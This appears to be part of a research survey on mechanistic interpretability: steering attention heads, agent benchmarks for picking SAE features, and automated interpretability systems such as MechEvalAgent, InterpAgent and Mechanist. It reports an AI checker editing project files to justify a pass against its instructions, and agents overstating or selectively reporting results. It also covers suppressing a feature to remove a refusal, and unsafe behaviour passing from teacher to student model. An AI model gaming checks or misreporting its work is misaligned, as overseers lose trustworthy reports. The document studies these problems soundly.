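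Rescaling attention heads strengthens, weakens or reverses their existing outputs, so it requires no new direction. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) chooses which heads to rescale using a list of words for a concept, such as country names. Each word has a direction in the matrix that turns activations into logits. For every head, a program picks the word direction that best matches the head's outputs across a dataset, fits the outputs with it, and repeats on the part left unexplained, typically 50 times. The head's score is the share of variation in its outputs that these directions explain.

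In Mistral-7B, multiplying the outputs of the top eight heads for countries (0.8% of all heads) by −1 clearly reduced accuracy on questions whose answer was a country. Accuracy on other questions fell more slowly. Doing the same to 32 heads chosen for offensive words cut toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. When ten sets of random heads from the same layers were reversed instead, the median changes in toxic responses were +13% and −5%, respectively. Rescaling can also promote a concept. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which describes images, multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by 5 raised the number of words for colours, sentiments or quantities by more than 60%.

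*From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) uses a simpler pair of methods, SAMD and SAMI. SAMD represents the concept as a direction and scores each head by the average cosine similarity between its output and that direction. Because cosine similarity ignores length, a head with a very small output can score as high as one with a large output. SAMI multiplies the outputs of the top 3 to 10 heads by a single number.

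One paper used an SAE feature for "French" in Gemma-2-2B-it to select 5 of the model's 208 attention heads. Multiplying these heads' outputs by −1 reduced the share of French questions answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE feature itself reduced it to 3.98% at best. The same approach improved scores on school-level mathematics only slightly, from 84.61% to 85.44% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 54.36% to 56.71% for Gemma-7B. The paper's headline gain of 1.6 points is the average of these two improvements. The concept direction for mathematics came from 100 test-set questions, without their answers, so the gain might be smaller on unrelated problems.

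### Can agents choose a feature to steer with?

In September 2026, Tan and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, including languages, cats, tax filing, weather forecasts and clinical symptoms. For each task, an agent must find the best feature for the concept among the 131,072 in an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-it. The agent writes texts and receives either the features they activate most or the activations of features it names. It then submits one feature. Ten agents each attempted every task three times, for a total of 600 attempts.

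Three scores compare the submission with a reference feature chosen by experts:

- **Rank** measures how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all others. If its average rank on relevant texts is $r$ and the reference's is $r_{\text{exp}}$, the score is $100 \times 2r_{\text{exp}}/(r + r_{\text{exp}})$. Equal ranks give 100.
- **Selectivity** is $100 \times (2A - 1)$, with a minimum of 0. $A$ is the probability that a random relevant text activates the feature more than a random control text, so chance gives 0.
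- **Steering** measures how much of the concept appears when the feature's direction is added to the model's activations. GPT-4o rates each response from 0 to 4 without knowing how it was produced. The score is the average rating minus the higher of two controls, divided by 4 and multiplied by 100, again with a minimum of 0. The controls are unsteered text and text steered with a random direction of equal length.

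| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
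| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best agent nearly matched the experts on selectivity, but the best steering score was only a little over half the reference's. Steering scores were probably lower because the agents could measure activations but could not try steering before they submitted, so they had to predict a causal effect from correlations. The experts also had an advantage on selectivity because they had used the evaluation texts to choose their features. Stronger models have come out since September, and scores on this benchmark rose with general ability.

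The reference is not always the best feature for steering either. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with an average rank of 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so its rank score was only 3.97. But it scored 88.75 on steering, while the reference scored 85.00. Because rank makes up a third of the overall score, the overall score undervalues features that respond weakly but steer well.

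Many of the agents' experiments were well designed. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded to cats at 32.92. It then tested the phrases "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", got responses of 44.00 and 24.54, and rejected the feature because it seemed to detect the letters "cat".

The agents had more trouble interpreting their results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, the same model compared a passage with its translations and submitted a feature that responded at 3.81 to the Portuguese and 4.50 to the English. Steering with it had no effect. GLM-5.2 tested its feature for clinical symptoms on a patient history it had written without any symptoms. The feature responded at 70.25, but the agent treated this as negligible in its report. When the evaluators steered with the feature, the steered model answered a request to introduce itself with a rambling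 medical history. A fixed rule could catch such mistakes, for example by rejecting any feature that responds more strongly to a control than to the target.

Agents also passed over good candidates. In 21 of 60 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 had the expert feature in its search results but never tested it directly. More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K3 wrote roughly 39 texts per task and ranked first, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote roughly 115 and ranked seventh.

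### Is the place where a behaviour is computed the place to change it?

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the components most involved in recalling a fact are not always the best ones to edit. One reason is that information stays in the residual stream after a component writes it. If layer 5 writes a fact and layer 20 reads it, a change at layer 12 can work even though nothing at layer 12 computes the fact.

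Recent results support this separation in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of location in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, Dream, localisation scores fell after the early and middle layers, but edits kept working over a much wider range of layers, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.33. The relationship varied between models, so the researchers tested edits directly to choose where to edit.

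Detecting a behaviour from an activation is an even weaker guide to where to intervene. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, found in five model families that a classifier could detect the behaviour at much earlier layers than those where steering changed it. In a Qwen model, steering at layer 24 changed the behaviour in 23% of cases, while steering at layers 12 and 20 never did. The effective layers also differed between families, so a target found in one model may not work in another.

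Jing and colleagues tested whether anything could predict where steering would work. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, measures of how well an activation separated right from wrong answers added little. A small trial intervention was much more informative. They steered at a strength of 0.1 and used the response to predict the results at 0.25 and 0.5. Across three models, these predictions ranked a success above a failure about 80% to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. The study did not use activation patching to localise the facts, so it does not show that patching scores would be equally uninformative.

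Localisation did help Basile and colleagues, whose selected heads changed the intended concept far more than random heads did. They scored heads by what they write, which is closer to a head's effect on the output than what activates it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a task in which removing a single attention connection eliminated 94% of the effect of an edit, while removing matched connections did not. In a related task, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, although one or two directions were enough to make the edit in both tasks.

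A practical pipeline can use localisation to shortlist locations and then try a weak intervention at each one. When the aim is to explain a mechanism, the location itself matters, and an edit that works elsewhere does not show that the search was wrong.

### Signs of a bad intervention

Degraded text is the easiest sign to see, but it can still distort a score. When Su and colleagues multiplied the heads for "San Francisco" by 10,000, the model repeated the city's description instead of listing five Californian cities. In SAEScientist-Bench, one feature for property listings scored 94 on steering but broke 52.5% of the responses, which the steering score did not penalize.

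Incoherent output can also make an intervention look weaker than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) steered a model towards harmful answers. As steering strength increased, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses stayed coherent. At higher strengths the measured share fell, but only because so much of the text had become incoherent. At the next strength up, 87% of the coherent responses were harmful. Coherence therefore needs a separate score at every strength.

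Side effects show up only if someone tests for them. Reversing the "San Francisco" heads made the model name New York City and London as cities in California, so the change affected more than the name "San Francisco". Jing and colleagues measured effects on related facts and on general abilities separately. They counted an intervention as clean only if it changed the target at a strength that harmed neither. Their selection program could also return no intervention.

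If random directions produce the same effect as the chosen one, we can't learn anything about the chosen direction from that effect. Jing and colleagues set a success threshold that a random direction would rarely pass, but each random direction had several chances, and 9.5% still succeeded at one layer. The best learned directions at that layer succeeded in 13.1% of cases, only 3.6 percentage points more. The gap was far wider in Qwen3.5-2B-Base, where the best learned directions succeeded in 32.0% of cases and random ones in 8.6%.

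Random directions used as controls must have the same length as the chosen one, and random heads should come from the same layers. Even then, they are lenient controls. In an activation with 3,584 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any direction that matters, so almost any direction related to the model's text could beat it. A direction for an unrelated concept, built the same way, is a stricter control.

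## Judging automated explanations when the answer is not known

Automated systems can explain components much faster than people can check the explanations. OpenAI released labels for 307,200 neurons at once, but *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed 2.2 hours on average to check one piece of interpretability research. Most components also have no known correct explanation. A network built from a known program has one, but for an ordinary language model the best available answer is usually a description that other researchers worked out by hand.

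### Replicating published circuits

An obvious test is to give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and compare the agent's conclusions with theirs. Tal Haklay and colleagues ran this test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), then examined how informative the comparison was.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. It received a list of the circuit's components and 20 prompts for a task, and studied one component at a time with four tools. One tool patched activations, another listed attention weights, and a third numbered the tokens in a prompt. The fourth, the logit lens, applied the network's final matrix to a component's output to show which tokens the component promotes.

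In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose its next experiments, often on prompts it had written itself. Its instructions required at least some patching. After it had described every component, Claude grouped those with similar descriptions, without running further experiments.

| Task | Network | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
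| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colour of a listed object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Contents of a named box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

A judge model, GPT-5, read each explanation and picked the closest of the published descriptions for that circuit. The team used three measures:

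- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose explanation GPT-5 matched to the right published group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** applies the same test to the description of each group the agent formed. A group's score is the share of its members that belong to the published group GPT-5 picked, and the measure averages these scores.
- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whatever way gives the most overlap, then counts the components that fall in matching groups.

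For example, suppose the published groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the agent's are {A, B} and {C, D, E}. The best pairing puts four of the five components in matching groups, so the assignment accuracy is 80%. If GPT-5 matches each group to the right description, the groups score 2/2 and 2/3, and the cluster functionality accuracy is 83%.

As a baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 also explained every component in a single pass. It received results from the same tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen counterfactual prompts for the patching, and could not request more. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed. Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, but the agent did no better overall than the baseline.

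The judge, GPT-5, also had an easier task because it chose from a short list. In the later-year circuit, one published group contains all the heads and the other contains all the MLP layers, so an explanation that revealed only the type of component could have been enough for a correct match.

### What agreement with published work can hide

Published labels can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. The team then measured the head's attention on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the highest weight in only 42% of cases. These texts were not IOI prompts, so the label might still be right for those. But an evaluation that treats the label as correct would penalise an agent for reporting its experimental results.

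The box task has a similar problem on a larger scale. The published analysis labels 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as "value fetchers", meaning that they retrieve the object in the queried box. Across 500 prompts, head 15.5 attended most to the correct object 90% of the time, but head 14.13 did so only 2% of the time. Head 24.5 promoted one of the wrong objects above all other tokens in 66% of cases.

Comparing final answers also ignores how a system reached them. When the agent studied head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, it tried other verbs, a different order of names and sentences with three people. It concluded that the head works for people's names but not for things such as companies. The evaluation gave the agent no credit for running these tests, which the single-pass baseline could not do. It also had no penalty for the agent's claim that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary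 sense", which none of the agent's experiments supported.

The third problem is memorisation. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools, it listed every published name mover, S-inhibition, duplicate-token, previous-token and induction head. Its only mistake in these classes was to label two extra heads as duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

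This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Its explanations were also imperfect even though it could recite the answers, so an imperfect score is no evidence that a model is working from the experiments alone.

A model can sometimes guess how a circuit works without having memorised it. Claude said it did not know the published circuit for the box task, but it outlined a similar algorithm after seeing one example. The literature describes only a few types of head, so a plausible guess will often be right.

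### The noise experiment

To find out how much Claude relied on the results, the team corrupted them. For each result on the IOI task, a program made a shuffled copy and mixed the two:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Suppose a head's attention weights on three tokens are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the shuffled copy is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent receives 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. At $\alpha = 0.7$, it receives 0.31, 0.10 and 0.59, so the third token wrongly appears to matter most.

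Accuracy changed little up to a noise level of about 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the single-pass baseline. Claude was therefore relying at least partly on the evidence, not just reciting the published roles. The results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because Claude may have either filled the gaps from memory or recovered the real pattern by comparing several prompts.

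The fall at high noise does not rule out memorisation either. Shuffled results are misleading rather than missing, so a model that remembered the circuit might still change its answer when the results contradicted it. The instructions name the layer and head under study, so a sharper test would be to tell the agent it was studying head 9.9 while running its tools on head 5.5. Answering "name mover" would then suggest that it relied on memory, and answering "induction head" would suggest that it relied on the evidence.

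### Swapping the weights of two heads

The team also proposed a test that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output.

For each pair of heads, a program first exchanges the query and key matrices and compares the network's next-token probabilities before and after the exchange. It then does the same for the value and output matrices. The distance between the heads is

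$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{QK}}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{OV}}}\right)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R),\qquad R=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is zero when the exchange changes nothing. The team measured these distances on 40 prompts per task and used them to score each way of grouping the heads. A head's silhouette score is

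$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A negative score means that the head is more interchangeable with another group than with its own. The table shows the average score over all heads in each circuit. The later-year task is missing because all its heads belong to one published group.

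| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | Single pass, mean | Single pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
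| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task but usually fell short of the published groups. Even the published groups are not well separated. By a common rule of thumb, an average below 0.25 is too low to indicate even weak clusters. The agent's lead on IOI in GPT-2 small is also uncertain, because scores varied between runs by about as much as the two systems differed.

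On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groupings. The rank correlation was between 0.32 and 0.74 on those tasks and close to zero on the fifth, IOI in Pythia. The score could therefore help a researcher choose among several runs when no published answer exists.

This test checks only the grouping, not whether a description is true. If an agent grouped the three name movers but described them as heads that count commas, its score would be the same. Two heads can also look interchangeable because neither does much on the task. And two heads that do the same job in different layers may fail the test, because each head's weights developed to work with the activations in its own layer.

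### Checking research against its code and data

Without a correct answer, it is still possible to check whether the experiments support the explanation. Bai and colleagues built a system for this in February 2026 called MechEvalAgent, which runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It reads a project's plan, report, code and data, then works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions on three subjects:

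- **Coherence:** do the code and results match the plan and support the conclusions?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does a fresh attempt produce the same results? The agent that repeats the work cannot see the original report.
- **Generalisability:** does the finding hold for a new model or new data?

The team tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, AI agents had tried to replicate published findings, and in another ten, agents had investigated open questions. The other ten were code repositories written by people. One of three experts on the team checked each project with the same questions.

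MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported another 51 that they did not. Some of those 51 reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether a repeated block of code counts as redundant. Only one expert checked each project, so it is also unclear how many of the 51 a second expert would have found.

When the system could not run the code, its average agreement with the experts fell sharply, to about 45%, whether it could read only the report or could see the code too. In one replication of the IOI circuit, an agent had concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the full network's performance. In another project, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full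 dataset was 0.72.

The experts caught some mistakes that the system missed. For example, one agent had reported a neuron's effect as an average over a whole task when the figure came from translation alone. The checker also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, so the team restricted its access and tracked every change.

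An explanation can be wrong even when the result it explains is reproducible. For example, HYVE's planned ablation of the head that averages its inputs could give the same result every time without showing how the head distributes its attention.

### Checking the judge

Many of these evaluations rely on a language model to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing, so researchers have to test the judge as well. Khan and colleagues had people score 68 of the component descriptions in their benchmark. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.83 between two people and 0.76 between the people and the judge models.

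Both judges were also among the models tested. Models tend to favour their own writing, which is one reason only the lower of the two scores counted. Taking the lower score helps less if the judges make the same mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how strongly judges' errors correlate, as well as their accuracy and their sensitivity to the order and length of answers.

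A judge's agreement with people also depends on who supplies the human ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The summaries did not concern neural networks, but the result is a reason to report who supplied the human ratings for any judge.

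A good score may not depend on the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in the evaluation data that could inflate scores. One simple control is to score each component with an explanation written for a different component. If the score barely changes, it is weak evidence that the original explanation is correct.

### Answers that the agent cannot look up

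Networks with known circuits, as in HYVE's benchmark, avoid both memorisation and doubtful human labels, but they are much simpler than real language models.

Unpublished circuits make a more realistic test. Khan and colleagues came close to this by using the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, which was published after the reported training cutoffs of the proprietary models they tested. Such a circuit is no longer a good test once newer models have trained on the paper or an agent can search the web.

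In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in API credits for each. The original authors graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one project, the agent tried a few signals from inside a network and concluded that no internal signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

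The same arrangement would suit a newly explained circuit, and the people who had spent months on it would be well placed to judge the agent's reasoning. But the review takes days of expert time, and the reviewers know that an AI did the work and may prefer their own approach. Their explanation could also be wrong, as the published labels for head 2.6 and the value fetchers may be.

Evaluators can judge an explanation without knowing the correct one by asking whether it helps someone predict the result of an experiment they have not seen, then running the experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this with edits to prompts in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

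Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, including SAE features with automated labels. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, and the results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' output usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

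This test has limits too. Useful information about a model's internals may not help with prompt edits, especially if the text already reveals the answer. Claude also could not intervene on the model, because that would have let it approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict.

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI-written explanations of machine-learning experiments help a model predict the results. The model predicts each result from a description of the experiment alone, from the description plus the matching explanation, and, as a control, from the description plus an explanation of another experiment. If the matching explanation contains useful information about that particular experiment, the average error should be lowest with it. On one set of 72 experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average errors were 0.02056 with the description alone, 0.02041 with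 the matching explanation and 0.02023 with the swapped one. The matching explanations barely lowered the error and did slightly worse than the swapped ones, so there is no good evidence that they helped. Yet the matching explanations made repeated predictions 64.5% more consistent and the swapped ones made them 59.1% more consistent, so a test of consistency alone would have made even the wrong explanations look useful.

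In a separate check, an explanation that the researchers wrote for a known mechanism did reduce the error by 2.6 percentage points, so the method can detect a helpful explanation.

The test for an explanation of a component would be predicting the result of an intervention, preferably one for which competing explanations imply different results. For example, Wang and colleagues used a patch with the first two names swapped to separate name from position in the S-inhibition heads.

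## Running the whole sequence without a researcher

HYVE starts from a circuit someone else has found, and the agents in SAEScientist-Bench stop once they submit a feature. In 2026, researchers also built systems that join the steps, so a single run can go from a question to a candidate component, an explanation and sometimes an intervention. People still do more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. As agents take over more of the research, it matters more whether they report their results honestly.

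### InterpAgent: features that separate groups of prompts

InterpAgent, the two-loop system from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026), takes a request in ordinary language, such as "find features selective for Spanish text". A supervising agent passes the request first to FeatureFinder, which looks for candidate features, and then to FeatureExplainer, which writes and tests descriptions of them. Most of the experiments used SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 models.

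FeatureFinder runs labelled groups of prompts through the model and records how active every feature is on every prompt. It then narrows the features down statistically:

1. For each feature, a rank-sum test compares the activations on one group with those on all other prompts. Suppose a feature's activations are 5, 7 and 9 on three Spanish prompts and 0, 1 and 6 on three others. The Spanish prompt has the higher activation in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, where chance would give about 4.5.
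2. The program corrects for the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.001, testing 10,000 irrelevant features would produce about 10 false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which $p_{(i)} \le 0.001\,i/m$, and keeps everything up to that point. With 10,000 features, the hundredth smallest p-value meets this condition if it is at most 0.00001.
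3. The program drops features whose difference is reliable but small. Among other limits, the gap between the two averages must exceed 0.3 standard deviations.
4. A language model screens the remaining features for relevance.

In a test on five language families, the statistical steps returned 8,353 candidates and the language model kept 69. The remaining features were more active on their own group of prompts than on random controls, but this is weak confirmation because the program had selected them for that difference.

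FeatureFinder can find only features that separate the groups a person has defined. In a transformer with mostly zero weights, other researchers had spent about a day identifying four neurons that help the model close a quotation mark. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes. It missed a third because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, which were separate groups in the search.

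The developers also tried to recover the groups without labels, by clustering prompts with similar activations. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, the clusters scored 0.315 for agreement with the true languages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 3,400 prompts in 17 languages, the same settings produced 271 clusters and a score of 0.024. They leave discovery without labels to future work.

FeatureExplainer starts with a feature label generated in one pass. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, runs them, and scores the label on seven measures, including the detection and fuzzing tests described earlier. It then revises the label up to four times and ranks all versions by their average position across the seven measures.

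| Model writing the labels | Features | One-pass label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These win rates are weaker evidence for revision than they seem, because the comparison pits one original label against as many as four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. Gemini's result is about what chance would give, and Claude's 50 wins out of 60 are only two more than the expected 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original label did better than an average revision. A fairer test would compare the original only with the final version. All three models are now old, and newer ones may revise labels better.

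The scores are noisy. One revised description of a feature mentioned informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, and the feature was 2.5 standard deviations more active on the prompts that should activate it than on the controls. Another revision had almost the same wording, but the feature was 0.7 standard deviations less active on the prompts written for that revision than on the controls. With only 24 prompts, a description's rank may depend heavily on which prompts the agent writes.

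The steering test is optional and by default does not affect the ranking, so a description can rank first without any evidence that changing the feature changes the output. The developers used steering in an example safety audit. A user asked for a feature connected with hazardous content, and FeatureFinder compared sensitive prompts with harmless ones. The agent then suppressed the best candidate's direction in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. The model no longer refused a sensitive request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless questions normally. This is a causal result, but it rests on a few prompts. The controls varied the request and not the direction, so they do not show what suppressing a random direction of the same length would have done.

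### Mechanist: from a topic to an experiment

InterpAgent needs to know which concept to look for. Mechanist, a system from August 2026, starts from a topic and chooses its own hypotheses. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, divide the work among four agents, with a fifth program to coordinate them:

- The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work and another of 43 million papers in 26 fields, then proposes a mechanism.
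- The experiment agent chooses the data, model, metric and method. It has a library of 32 methods, including activation patching, ACDC and EAP-IG, each with code and notes on how the method tends to fail.
- The verification agent checks that every reported result comes from a completed experiment. It then tests whether the conclusion holds with other methods, datasets or models.
- The iteration agent combines these findings with a separate review by GPT-5.4 and returns the work to the hypothesis or experiment agent if it needs revision.

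All four agents in the team's case studies used Claude Opus 4.7. The case study closest to a search for intervention targets concerned false beliefs. If a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, a model may wrongly answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes.

Mechanist ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B by their importance for each kind of question, then removed the top ones. Setting the output of head 4.1 to zero cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Removing a different set of heads, including 9.1, 7.5 and 12.1, cut accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. Removing random heads had little effect. The system found similar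 heads in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo, another family of open models.

Wang, Fang and colleagues call this a mechanism theory of belief. But the second result has a simpler reading. If those heads just help the model recall facts, removing them would leave it repeating whatever the prompt states. It would then usually be wrong about the final and always right about James, and the heads would have no special connection with belief. A prompt that attributes the wrong city to an old poster instead of a person would help separate the two explanations. Repeating the ablations with other replacement values would also be useful, since zeros have often given misleading results in earlier searches.

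The heads were useful intervention targets under either reading. Mechanist trained a small classifier to recognise the kind of question from the model's activations and strengthened the matching heads. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Adding a hint to the prompt raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points. The benefit of strengthening the heads decreased with model size, and all three models are far smaller than current ones.

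Another case study aimed to make Evo2-7B, a model that writes DNA sequences, produce proteins with more alpha helices, a common spiral structure. Mechanist searched the existing descriptions of an SAE's features, picked one for alpha helices and steered with it. Across 900 sequences, the predicted helical content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, compared with 43.2% when steering with a random feature. Higher strengths raised it further, but far fewer sequences contained a valid stretch of protein-coding DNA, so the system chose the strongest setting before that decline. The helical content figures are predictions from a protein-folding model, not laboratory measurements.

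The remaining discovery is that a teacher model can pass on unsafe behavior to a student model through answers judged safe. Earlier researchers had found that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from unrelated text that the teacher wrote. Mechanist trained a teacher to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and trained a student on them. The student then answered 48.6% of laboratory questions unsafely, compared with 18.3% for a student of a normal teacher. A teacher that preferred bananas also passed on that preference through pictures of other fruit.

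The laboratory advice may not have been entirely safe. One answer that passed the filter recommended storing used needles and blades "in containers", without specifying puncture-proof ones, and such vague advice could account for part of the effect. The paper also names two different teachers, Qwen3.5-9B in the main text and Qwen2.5-7B in the appendix. This matters because the teacher and student start from the same model in the standard version of this experiment.

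### How Mechanist's work was checked, and what people supplied

The checks in the case studies were control conditions, repeated training runs and tests on other models. To measure how reliable Mechanist's experiments were more generally, the team gave it the central claims of 16 recent papers to test, without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the results.

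The experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 9 to 13 points lower, and the language-model judges also ranked Mechanist first. The method library seems to have helped. In steering experiments, for example, Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed value. Mechanist scored only 67.4% on safety topics, however.

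This is good evidence that a curated library makes an agent's experiments more careful. It is weaker evidence about the agent's discoveries, because testing a claim that a published paper already supports is easier than finding a true one, and an agent that starts with a correct claim is unlikely to be misled by a bad hypothesis.

People gave Mechanist its topic, computing limits and success criteria, and built its databases and method library. Users can redirect the work at any stage. Mechanist can run without further guidance, but Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people keep control of the goals and evaluation criteria to keep the findings reliable. That arrangement is not fully automated under the strict definition used here, which requires the system to choose the metric.

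### Turning activations into text and back

Both systems still work with a fixed set of heads, neurons or features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take a different approach, which Anthropic published in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates a whole activation into a few paragraphs of text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

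- The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description $z$.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation, giving $\hat h$.

Training minimises the average squared error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2$. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer's output is a sequence of separate words, which gradients cannot pass through, so it learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation.

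The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

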